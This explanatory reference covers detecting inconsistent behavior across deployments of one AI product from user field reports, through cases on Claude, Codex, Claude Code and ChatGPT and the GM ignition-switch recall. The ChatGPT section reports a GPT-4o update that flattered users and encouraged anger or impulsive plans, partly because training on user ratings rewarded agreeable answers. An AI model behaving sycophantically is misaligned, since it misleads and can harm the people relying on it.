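# Using field reports to detect inconsistent behavior across deployed AI systems

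## What counts as inconsistent behavior, and what can a field report show?

An AI system sold to many customers under one name does not always behave the same way for all of them. Suppose two hospitals, North and South, use the same AI note-taker, a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note for the doctor to sign. Doctors at North keep reporting wrong drug doses in their drafts, while doctors at South report none. The note-taker may work worse at North, or North's doctors may see more patients or complain more readily. This reference covers when complaints like North's can reveal a real difference between systems that customers take to be identical.

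The two hospitals are invented, but studies have found real errors of this kind. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial note-takers. In one consultation, the clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the draft note listed "500mg up to four times daily", half the maximum dose prescribed. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) categorized comments that doctors at the University of California, San Francisco submitted about a note-taker they were using. Of the safety-related comments, 18.5% were about wrong medication names, doses or instructions. Neither study compared the same product across hospitals.

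### Terms

A *field report* is an account of a problem with a product in real use, sent by someone who used the product or was harmed by it. A *deployment* is one AI system as it runs for a particular set of users, so North's note-taker is one deployment and South's is another. *Exposure* is how much people use a deployment, counted in notes, patients, sessions or miles.

The *configuration* of a deployment is everything that determines how it behaves: the model version, the instructions and settings, the surrounding software, the hardware and the data it can reach. A product name specifies very little of this. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters (the *weights*) so that any company can host them. They concluded that the model's name does not identify what a customer is using.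 Their definition of a hosted service has eight parts, including the model variant, the company hosting it, the length of text it accepts and the time of measurement. Time matters because a configuration can change overnight while the name stays the same.

Behavior is *inconsistent* when deployments that a company presents as the same system differ in how often or how badly they fail on comparable tasks. A note-taker that makes errors with a ten-drug regimen at North but records a sore throat correctly at South has not behaved inconsistently, because the first task is harder.

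### How identical systems come to differ

The simplest cause of inconsistent behavior is that some sites still use an old version. Epic Systems, a US health-records company, sells hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Epic figures reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), 95 health care organizations used the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 still used the first. Users may be unable to tell which version they have. Fox and colleagues could not get a version identifier from any of the three products they studied, so they had to label their results by date.

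Two deployments of the same model version can run under different instructions. Most products built on language models start each session by giving the model a standing text called a *system prompt*. It sets the assistant's role, tools, output format and grounds for refusal, and companies rarely publish it, according to *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026). How much the prompt affects outputs depends on the task. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) reports experiments in which the choice of prompt explained on average 24.4% of the variance in how similar outputs were within a benchmark. The figure was 42.9% for math word problems that a model solves step by step and 1.7% for a broad exam with standard answers. If that pattern holds elsewhere, two deployments could get similar exam scores but write noticeably different clinical notes.

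Even paying customers cannot see some of this text. For *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) sent a one-line question to many models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to the companies hosting them. The question was billed as 12 input tokens (word fragments) on GPT-4o and 1,247 on Grok 4.7. The surplus was the same for every message, which suggests a fixed block of added text. Parikh could not see this text or tell whether OpenRouter or the model's developer had added it.

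Default settings vary too. Many models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the host decides whether they do so by default. Parikh tested 15 endpoints (addresses customers send requests to) offering DeepSeek V4 Flash. The model reasoned on at least 99% of calls at 11 of them, on 38% at one, and never at the other three. Sampling settings, which control how random each word choice is, can also cause inconsistent behavior. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, from the team behind the open Kimi models, traces many user complaints about odd test scores to wrong sampling settings.

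Two hosts running the same weights at the same numerical precision should in theory produce the same results. *Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025), written for OpenRouter, explains that in practice they do not, because running a model for many customers at once is complicated and hosts make mistakes. Some hosts also store the weights at lower precision to save money. Parikh compared 96 endpoints of 13 open models with other hosts of the same model, and 22 gave detectably different answers. Outright substitution was rare, since 92 of the 96 endpoints still resembled the advertised model more than any other. One endpoint advertised as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was serving Google's Gemma 4.

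A deployed system's behavior also depends on the data it can reach. Epic's sepsis model gives no dependable score in a patient's first hour without a complete blood count, and hospitals differ in how fast they draw and process one. For this reason, Wong and colleagues had to leave out 30.1% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan and 9.8% at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Note-takers depend on the patient record in a similar way. Fox and colleagues gave their three products no record, and the products often invented a name, a sex or a date. At least one verified failure appeared in 31.3% of the notes, or 24.8% when invented identities and dates, which a linked record might have prevented, are excluded. The same software could therefore have quite different error rates at a hospital that connects its records and one that does not.

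The people and tasks a deployment serves lie outside its configuration, yet they change its results as much as anything above.

### Four explanations for one complaint

A doctor at North who finds a wrong dose in a draft cannot tell from the draft why the dose is wrong. Inconsistent behavior is only one of at least four possible explanations.

The error may be due to chance. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and switching the randomness off does not make them fully repeatable. Parikh cites an experiment in which one model, with its randomness setting at zero, gave 80 distinct answers to 1,000 identical requests. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) traces the effect to the way servers group requests from different users into batches. Batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. This can change one word of the answer,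 and the words after it can then change too. Two bad notes in a week may therefore be chance, and South could get as many next week.

Alternatively, the product may have changed for everyone. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that providers can replace a model with a new version under the same name without announcing it. Errors would then rise at both North and South around the same date, but if only North's doctors report them, a general decline looks like a local fault. A gradual release makes the two harder to tell apart, because the hospitals use different versions for some weeks.

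The relevant explanation here is a fault in one configuration, such as an outdated drug list or a badly worded instruction in North's deployment. Such a fault is recognizable because it stays with the configuration. South's consultations would go wrong if someone replayed them through North's system, and North's consultations would come out right on South's system.

Finally, the same system may fail more often at one site because the cases there are harder. In the corpus of Fox and colleagues, at least one verified failure appeared in 43.4% of the notes from recorded UK primary-care consultations and 28.3% of those from US outpatient visits. The same three products wrote both sets of notes in the same proportions, and only the recordings differed. A hospital network that compared two sites on raw error rates could easily mistake a gap of that size for a defect.

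In real deployments, several of these explanations often apply at once. Wong and colleagues evaluated Epic's second sepsis model at four US health systems by measuring the probability that it scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This probability ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. They suspect that harder cases explain the gap, because the two sites made up only of specialist referral centers did worst and had more patients whose sepsis began later in their stay. But each site had also tuned the model on its own past patients, so the four configurations differed too, and the study cannot separate the effect of the cases from that of the configurations.

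Someone who can see the tasks given to AI systems can compare the systems on similar tasks. OpenRouter checks whether models call outside software tools correctly. According to Clark, it made hosts comparable by reducing the weight of large customers, comparing hosts within a single customer's application, and checking that the tool requests were similarly complex. A hospital's complaint inbox contains none of this information unless someone adds it.

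### From problems to reports

Even on identical tasks, the number of reports a deployment produces depends on more than its faults:

reports = exposure × problem rate × reporting rate

The *problem rate* is the share of uses in which something goes wrong, and the *reporting rate* is the share of those problems that someone reports. Whoever runs the inbox sees only the number of reports. The two comparisons below use invented monthly figures to show how this can lead to wrong conclusions.

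| | Notes written | Problem rate | Wrong doses | Reporting rate | Reports | Reports per 1,000 notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal counts** | | | | | | |
| North | 40,000 | 0.5% | 200 | 10% | 20 | 0.5 |
| South | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 10% | 20 | 2 |
| **Unequal counts** | | | | | | |
| North | 20,000 | 1% | 200 | 30% | 60 | 3 |
| South | 20,000 | 1% | 200 | 5% | 10 | 0.5 |

In the first comparison, South's note-taker gets doses wrong four times as often as the other hospital's. A manager who looks only at the totals would miss this, because each hospital sends 20 reports. South produces fewer notes, so the difference appears when reports are divided by the number of notes, with 2 reports per 1,000 notes at South and 0.5 at the other hospital.

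Dividing by exposure does not correct the second comparison. The two deployments are equally accurate and equally busy, but North sends six times as many reports because its doctors report 30% of the errors they meet and South's report 5%. The reports alone cannot distinguish this from a sixfold difference in error rates. Analysts need information about reporting habits from another source, or at least a limit on how much those habits can differ. If North's doctors could plausibly be at most twice as likely as South's to report an error, a sixfold gap in reports per note would imply at least a threefold gap in error rates.

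The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives the same warning about MAUDE, its public database of suspected medical device problems. According to its page *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the reports are not meant for calculating how often problems occur or for comparing devices. The FDA's reasons include underreporting and missing information about how often people use each device, the two unknowns in the table.

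The identity leaves out mistaken reports. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller version, with a second term for uses that went well but led to a complaint anyway. This term can be large when problems are rare, because correct notes then far outnumber wrong ones. For example, if 0.5% of 20,000 notes have a wrong dose, a 20% reporting rate for those 100 notes yields 20 reports. If one in every thousand correct notes also draws a mistaken complaint, that adds about 20 more, so about half the reports are mistaken.

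People must also agree on what counts as a problem. Fox and colleagues had an AI reviewer judge the same set of suspected errors twice, changing only its instructions. It confirmed 9.3% of them under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones. Doctors have no shared instructions, so a hospital where they report every missing detail will look worse than one where they report only dangerous errors.

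### One report and many

Detecting inconsistency requires comparing deployments, and a single report describes only one. North's first complaint can establish that a wrong dose reached a draft, which may be reason enough to act, but it contains no information about South. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) write in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that one person's bad experience does not by itself imply a problem with the system, though an accumulation of similar ones may.

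Accumulating reports makes it easier to distinguish a real difference from chance. If North and South write equally many notes and have equal problem rates and reporting rates, each new report is equally likely to come from either hospital. With five reports in all, a split of four to one or more uneven happens more than a third of the time. With 25, a split of 20 to 5 or more uneven happens about 0.4% of the time. The proportions are the same, but the larger set is hard to attribute to chance, so it is a *signal*, a pattern strong enough to justify an investigation. It does not prove a cause, because different reporting habits or harder cases at North could produce the same split.

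The coin-toss reasoning also assumes that reports arrive independently, but many can come from the same person. In the San Francisco data, complaints about sleep medicine formed the second-largest group of safety-related comments, and they appear to have come largely from one specialist who wrote in often. The most active doctor in the study sent 151 of the 467 comments. A hospital with one such doctor can look several times worse than one without, so it helps to count the people who report a problem as well as the reports.

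Detecting inconsistent behavior requires reports about one named system, each labeled with the deployment it came from. Public catalogs of AI incidents mostly collect news events involving any AI system, such as the New Orleans police's use of banned facial-recognition software. That entry describes what the police did with a system, but doesn't include the number of uses or a second site for comparison. Dai, Raji and colleagues exclude such catalogs from their 2026 framework because adding up the entries yields little more than a rough count of news events by type and severity of harm.

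## Have user reports exposed differences that developers' tests missed?

User reports have exposed such differences at least twice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published two detailed accounts of faults that users complained about for weeks while the company's own tests found nothing wrong. OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its programming assistant, and found several small problems but no large one. In each case, one product name covered many configurations, and the problems affected some more than others. The complaints prompted the investigations, but most gave engineers little information about where to look.

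### Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic sells access to Claude directly and through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The models run on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and the company aims to give customers the same quality on all of them. Three overlapping faults kept it from doing so between August 5 and mid-September 2025, according to its engineering report *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

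One fault sent ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version of the model, which could accept a million tokens of text at once. From August 5, about 0.8% of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests went to these servers and got worse answers. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, the way a company spreads requests across its servers, caused many more requests to be misrouted. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. On Amazon Bedrock it peaked at 0.18%, and on Vertex AI it was below 0.0004%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

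Some affected users fared much worse than others because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Suppose 1,000 people send 100 messages each, and 0.8% of the messages go to a faulty server. If each message were routed independently at random, about 55% of people would get at least one bad answer, and most of them would get only one or two. If routing were completely sticky and each person had a single conversation, eight people would get only bad answers and the other 992 would get none. Both cases produce 800 bad answers. Anthropic's routing was somewhere between these extremes, so customers had good reason to disagree about whether Claude had become much worse.

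Two other faults meanwhile caused different symptoms. One began on August 25, when Anthropic misconfigured servers that used Google's chips. Claude then occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or made obvious syntax errors in code. The problem lasted until August 28 for the models Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and until September 2 for Sonnet 4.

The remaining fault was in how the servers chose the next token. To save time, they used an approximate method to find the most probable candidates, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem until engineers removed it in late August, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Neither this bug nor the stray characters reached customers of Bedrock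 or Vertex AI.

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and releases it to a small group first. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its finished work can still pass a test. The faults were also harder to detect because they affected a small share of requests. Even if every misrouted answer had been worthless, a fault in 0.8% of requests could lower an average test score by at most 0.8 percentage points. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes an independent tracker that runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day. The score has to move by about 13.8 points on 50 tasks, or 2.3 points on 1,400 tasks, before the tracker counts the change as more than chance.

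A moderately sized test could have detected the 16% peak, but only if its requests took the same routes as customers' requests. One of Anthropic's remedies was to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. The token-selection bug was hard to find even for engineers who were looking for it, because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

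Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the work because they limit when engineers can read customers' conversations, especially those that nobody has submitted as feedback. When someone wrote on a forum that Claude had become worse, the engineers therefore had no conversation to examine.

According to Anthropic's postmortem, the first complaints, in early August, were hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback. The company began to investigate only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the load-balancing change, but engineers did not immediately connect the two. They had no clear way to match complaints with recent changes to the system.

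Once the investigation was under way, detailed reports helped more. On September 9, Anthropic thanked users on its public status page for reports that helped it "identify and isolate" the bugs (*Model output quality*, 2025). Opus 3 is the clearest example. Engineers first saw the token-selection bug in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on September 4. They then noticed user reports of problems with Opus 3 that fitted the same bug, and reversed the change there on September 12. They could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too as a precaution.

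### Codex, October 2025

Complaints about Codex increased around the launch of a new model, GPT-5-Codex, on September 15, 2025. According to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), neither employees' own use nor the main product statistics showed a problem, but OpenAI assigned a group of engineers to work only on the investigation for a week. OpenAI began by adding the information that was missing from the reports.

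Codex users can send a report by typing "/feedback". OpenAI rebuilt this command so that users could mark a result as good, bad or a bug and add a description. The rebuilt command also let engineers trace the reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. OpenAI planned to collect enough reports to notice an anomaly in any one cluster (a group of servers) or type of hardware. The team was soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day. Tibo gives no breakdown of reports by cluster or hardware, so it isn't clear whether any stood out.

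The published evidence of a hardware difference came from two other sources. Engineers ran the same tests on each type of hardware and saw slight performance problems on some older machines. They also trained models to relate hourly user retention, a measure of whether people keep using the product, to the model, Codex version, operating system, time of day, cluster, hardware and subscription plan behind each request. If people whose requests run on one type of machine stop using the product sooner than similar users on other machines, the hardware may be at fault. The retention data gave some support to the test results, and OpenAI removed the older hardware.

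Unlike complaints, retention covers people who leave without reporting anything. But it is an imprecise measure of answer quality, because people stop working for many unrelated reasons. Tibo says the test differences were slight but does not say how large the hardware effect was.

Reports were more useful for a bug with an obvious symptom. Some users received answers that changed language partway through, including an English code explanation that ended in Korean. OpenAI traced the problem to an error in constrained sampling, a technique that limits the model's choice of tokens so that its output fits a required format. The error affected less than 0.25% of sessions. A vague decline in quality in so few sessions would be almost impossible to notice from general complaints, but a few independent reports of unexpected Korean text give engineers something specific to look for.

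Other complaints had less to do with faulty configurations. When a conversation becomes too long for the model, Codex summarizes it and continues from the summary, a step called *compaction*. Tests confirmed that Codex performed worse the more often this happened within a session, and the share of sessions with compaction had been rising. Users were also connecting more outside tools to Codex. Both trends could make results worse on average even if every server behaved as before. Users also complained that tasks took longer, although response times had improved overall. In a few of the reported sessions, the model was retrying failed steps and waiting longer each time.

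OpenAI's team also tested successive versions of Codex, the effect of web search and two months of changes to the instructions, and found no decline from any of them. It reviewed more than 100 code changes in the software that passes requests to the model and found only two extra line breaks, which were harmless. The team found no single large problem to explain a steady decline. Tibo attributes the complaints to a combination of smaller faults and changes in behavior over time.

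OpenAI also made it harder for such differences to arise unnoticed. It required all employees to use the same setup as customers during the investigation. It also removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that let it turn on parts of Codex for some users and not others, and was removing 80 more.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

A few months later, users of Claude Code began to complain that it had become careless and forgetful. Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong, then explained that it had made some changes to reduce delays and token use, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*. On April 23 the company published a fuller explanation, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It had traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

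| Change | Dates in 2026 | Sessions affected | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, if the user kept the default | Claude seemed less intelligent |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, if the session had been idle for over an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
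| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

The complaints looked like a vague general decline because the problems began on different dates and affected users under different conditions. Two programmers using Opus 4.6 could have had very different experiences. One who always selected high effort and finished each session without a break would have noticed no change until April 16. Another who kept the default setting and often returned to a session after lunch would have seen results get worse on March 4 and again on March 26, improve on April 7 and April 10, and get worse once more on April 16. If both had described their experience online, they would have disagreed about when the trouble started, what it looked like and whether it existed. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish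 from normal variation in feedback.

One of the changes produced two kinds of complaint that seemed unrelated. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to the reasons for its edits. To reduce the cost of resuming an old session, Anthropic intended to delete this reasoning once, after an hour without activity. Because of a bug, the software deleted it again at every later turn, and Claude kept working with less and less record of what it was trying to do. The deletions also prevented the system from reusing stored text, so each request cost more to process. Anthropic believes this is why other users complained of reaching their usage limits too quickly.

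Employees did not see the same behavior. Many of them used a version of Claude Code for testing new features instead of the public version. An internal experiment with message queues made the deletion bug harder to reproduce. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when employees tested the public version. The bug had already passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software tests. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

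The instruction to write less had also passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers saw a 3% drop in performance on one test only during the investigation, when they removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. None of the three changes affected the API, which other companies' software uses to connect directly to Claude, so tests of the model alone would have found nothing wrong.

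Anthropic wrote that users who sent feedback from inside Claude Code or posted specific, reproducible examples "ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems". It did not say how many reports it needed or which ones mattered. The process was also slow. Rajesh Jethwa of the consultancy Digiterre told LeadDev that the explanation came roughly seven weeks after the first change.

### The outside audit of session logs

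One group of users measured what had changed. Claude Code saves a record of each session on the user's computer, and in early April Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed a public report based on such records. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits Ben Vanik with the data analysis. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, Vanik (2026) used Claude to analyze 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening or changing a file) from four software projects between January 30 and April 1, 2026.

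The main measure was how many files Claude read for each edit. A careful programmer reads the surrounding code before changing anything. The ratio fell from 6.6 reads per edit before February 13 to 2.0 between March 8 and March 23. Over the same period, the share of edits to files that Claude had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and the user interrupted Claude more than six times as often per tool call. Someone with these logs can tell when the change began and how large it was, which isn't possible from a complaint that Claude has become lazy.

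The cause was harder to establish. Vanik linked the decline to a change in early March, when Claude Code stopped showing the model's reasoning. Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that this change hid the reasoning but did not reduce it. He added that the saved records would no longer contain the reasoning text, which could mislead anyone analyzing them. But he named two other changes that could have reduced reasoning: the lower default effort in early March, and a new mode, introduced on February 9, in which the model sets its own thinking time. The February change fits the logs better, because the ratio had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, before any of the changes in Anthropic's later explanation.

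The user's work had also changed. He ran one to three sessions at a time in February and between five and ten or more in early March, spread over ten projects. Requests rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. Different projects may need different amounts of reading, so the new work could explain part of the fall in the ratio. The early baseline is also weak. The published percentages imply about 1,160 edits in the good period and about 14,900 in the bad one, and the weekly ratio had already dropped from 21.8 to 6.3 within the good period.

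For these reasons, the audit is good evidence that Claude behaved differently in this user's sessions, but much weaker evidence about why. It also covers only one group's work, with no second group for comparison. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes the symptoms in the audit as closely matching the three causes that Anthropic identified. They can match the first two at most, because the logs end on April 1 and the third cause, an instruction to write less, did not take effect until April 16.

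Vanik also tested a popular complaint that Claude was worst during US business hours, when demand was presumably highest, and did not confirm it. In the sessions after March 8, the estimated length of Claude's reasoning was 17.7% shorter outside working hours than during them. Hourly figures varied widely, and some rested on very few observations, but they did not clearly support the advice to work at quieter times.

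### ChatGPT's flattering update, April 2025

These investigations took weeks, but when a change reaches everyone at once, users can expose it in days. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger or impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, four days after the release began. Claude's routing fault lasted 30 days before Anthropic deployed a fix, and the lower reasoning effort in Claude Code lasted 34 days.

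The scale of the release helps explain the difference. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, as OpenAI noted in its first statement on the update, and they all received the new behavior within two days. Their complaints had the same starting date and described the same symptom, and few users could reply that their own ChatGPT was behaving normally. But the cases also differed in other ways. Flattery is easy to recognize in a single conversation, whereas a programmer may need days to notice that an assistant is reading fewer files. OpenAI was also watching closely because it had just released an update, while nobody at Anthropic expected a routine load-balancing change to affect answer quality.

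OpenAI's tests had missed the problem as well. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released the update anyway because the other results were positive. None of its pre-release checks tested for sycophancy.

User feedback had even helped cause the problem. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of individual answers, which can favor agreeable responses. Someone may approve of a flattering answer and later complain that ChatGPT flatters everyone. A company that looks only at ratings could therefore mistake this kind of fault for an improvement.

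### Complaints without a known fault

Users of AI products complain of decline much of the time, not only when something has gone wrong, which weakens these cases as evidence. In one week of August 2026, The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026) collected posts from people who thought that Perplexity had become lazy, that some providers had weakened DeepSeek and that Claude's answers had become terse. Others were angry about tighter limits on Codex or about Google's treatment of a Gemini model they liked. Some of these people may have met real faults, while others may have been reacting to a price, a usage limit or a change of style. People who read such posts may also start to see a decline in their own results.

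OpenAI received a growing number of complaints about Codex, gave its engineers a week to investigate, and found real but mostly small problems. It cannot say what share of the complaints those problems explain. If it had found nothing, it might not have published a report, and the episode would be missing from any list of such cases.

In their accounts, Anthropic and OpenAI describe the faults they found but do not report how many surges of complaints had no fault behind them. Without that number, it is impossible to calculate how reliably a surge indicates a serious fault. If a company sees 30 surges in a year and finds a serious fault behind three of them, a new surge has about a one-in-ten chance of leading to such a fault. If it sees only four surges and finds a serious fault behind three, the chance is about three in four. Both figures are compatible with the companies' accounts.

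Some faults also go unreported. Because Anthropic was already investigating misrouted requests elsewhere, it discovered that a few requests in a million had gone to the wrong servers on Vertex AI. Customers there would probably not have exposed the fault themselves. Reports also depend on someone watching the output. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that Claude Code sometimes passes work to a cheaper model, which users can see only in detailed logs. A programmer working with Claude directly may notice the drop in quality and correct it, but the same user warned that in an automated process it can go unnoticed until several tasks later.

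## What do vehicle defect complaints show about products that only look identical?

In 2006, General Motors (GM) strengthened a weak ignition switch but kept its part number. Cars with the weak switch could stall and crash without their airbags inflating, but the company's records did not distinguish them from cars with the stronger one. Drivers' reports differed sharply between older and newer cars, but GM's investigators did not learn why until 2013. An AI company that updates a model without renaming it creates the same problem for anyone trying to interpret complaints about it.

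### How complaints lead to a recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates suspected defects in vehicles sold in the United States and can require a recall. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts To Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015), a report by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, describes the agency's process at the time. Owners complain by letter, telephone or website. Manufacturers send "early warning" data every quarter. Much of this data is counts, such as the number of warranty claims for one type of component, which NHTSA cannot trace to particular cars without asking for more information. Manufacturers must also send documents about individual incidents, including every claim that a vehicle killed or injured someone.

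One NHTSA employee read all the owners' complaints and passed some to eight specialists, who looked for patterns and proposed investigations. Senior investigators reviewed the proposals, and the head of the defects office then decided whether to open an investigation. Many recalls begin with the manufacturer, which must notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect.

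The owners who complain to a regulator can be quite different people from those who complain to the manufacturer. In an investigation of power steering failures in the Saturn Ion, a small GM car, NHTSA counted 1,172 complaints that it had received and 3,620 that GM had received. Removing duplicates left 4,787, so only five complaints were on both lists. NHTSA had received about a quarter of the total. GM also had 30,560 warranty claims for the same problem. The investigation ended with a recall in 2014.

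### A new switch under an old number

The ignition switch was a separate fault. A small plunger and spring inside the switch hold the key in the "run" position. If they are too weak, a driver's knee or a heavy key ring can turn the key to "accessory". The engine then stops, the driver loses power steering and power brakes, and the airbags may not inflate in a crash. By June 2015, GM's compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths.

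GM's specification required a turning force of at least 15 newton-centimeters (N-cm) to move the key out of "run". The switch fell short of this in the supplier's tests in 2001 and early 2002, but the engineer responsible approved it anyway. GM admitted these facts in an agreement attached to the *Verified Complaint* (2015) of the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York. GM put the switch into the Ion in 2002, the Chevrolet Cobalt in 2004 and later several other models. Customers began to report problems almost immediately.

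In April 2006, the same engineer approved a longer plunger and a new spring, which made the key harder to turn. GM would normally have given the changed switch a new part number, but he told the supplier to keep the old one. From then on, nobody could tell a weak switch from a strong one without taking it apart.

The switches were very different inside. McSwain Engineering's *General Motors Ignition Switch*, a set of labeled photographs and X-rays, gives a turning force of 9.24 N-cm for a 2005 switch and 17.57 N-cm for a new replacement part. Even a car's model year did not show which switch it had. The plunger was 3.95 mm high in a Cobalt built in August 2006 and 4.77 mm high in one built in March 2007, and GM sold both cars as 2007 models.

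In spring 2012, a GM engineer visiting a salvage yard noticed that the key of a 2006 Cobalt turned too easily, and a colleague went to a bait shop for fishing scales to measure the force needed to turn it. In May they returned with better equipment and examined 44 cars. The switches in most cars from model years 2003 to 2007 were below the specification, but they began to meet it partway through the 2007 model year.

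### What the reports showed

By then, drivers' reports showed the same change. The counts below come from *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Ignition Switch*, slides that GM staff prepared for the committee that decides on recalls. They cover the Cobalt and two nearly identical Pontiacs. Dealers gave customers who complained a key insert, a small part that holds the key ring closer to the center of the key so that a knock or a heavy ring has less leverage.

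| Model year | Airbag failures | Stalling complaints to NHTSA | Early warning reports | Key inserts | Total | Total per 100,000 cars per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 11 | 12 | 56 | 169 | 248 | 19.6 |
| 2006 | 7 | 13 | 43 | 71 | 134 | 7.4 |
| 2007 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 6 | 22 | 1.3 |
| 2008 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | not given |
| 2009 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | not given |
| 2010 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not given |

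The last column adjusts for older cars having had more time to fail, and the 2005 cars still produced about 15 times as many reports as the 2007 cars. The airbag counts end on October 1, 2013, four months before GM announced the recall, so publicity about the recall cannot explain them. GM left out one airbag failure in a 2008 car because a faulty sensor had disabled the system before the crash.

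Part of the fifteenfold gap comes from key inserts rather than the switch. Inserts make up 246 of the 407 reports, and dealers gave them out under a service bulletin that at first did not cover 2007 cars. Without those reports, the gap between 2005 and 2007 cars is roughly sevenfold. The rate also fell by more than half between the 2005 and 2006 cars, and GM knew of no change that could explain the drop.

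The airbag failures fit the switch change least well. GM believed that strong switches entered production in early November 2006, but four of the five failures in 2007 cars were in cars built after that. Crash recorders also showed the key in "run" in eight of the 23 failures, so some failures may have had another cause. Someone with only the airbag counts could reasonably suspect that a part had changed around 2007, but could not have known which one.

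A comparison between two models, by contrast, made the same part appear to behave differently. The Ion used the same switch as the Cobalt, but GM had linked only two Ion airbag failures to it, neither of them confirmed. The Cobalt's crash recorder stored the key's position even after the power went off, while the Ion's recorder stopped working when the power did. An Ion that crashed with its key in "accessory" therefore left no record of the key's position.

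Reports of stalling did not depend on the recorder, and they made the two models look much more alike. *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Front Airbag Non-Deployment*, an earlier set of GM slides, gives the results of a 2012 search, which found 5.3 stalling reports per 100,000 cars per year for the 2005 Cobalt and 4.3 for the 2005 Ion. The proposal that went to the recall committee still covered only the Cobalt and its Pontiac versions. GM added the Ion and three other models less than three weeks after announcing that recall, and it later identified fatal crashes of 2004 Ions in which the switch may have disabled the airbags. An AI deployment that keeps no logs could likewise look safe because its failures were not recorded.

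### Six years without an explanation

John Sprague, a GM engineer who worked with the company's defense lawyers, began tracking Cobalt airbag failures in 2007. He noticed that they stopped after the 2007 model year and wondered whether GM had changed the ignition switch, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). In 2009, the engineer who had approved the change denied making one.

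The company's records seemed to confirm the denial. General Motors (2014) told NHTSA in a letter that a search had found no design change to explain why older switches turned more easily. Investigators then considered other parts, including an anti-theft system that GM had changed in the 2008 Cobalt. Two engineering studies, which ended in November 2012 and January 2013, were inconclusive. In early 2012, the switch engineer had again denied any relevant change.

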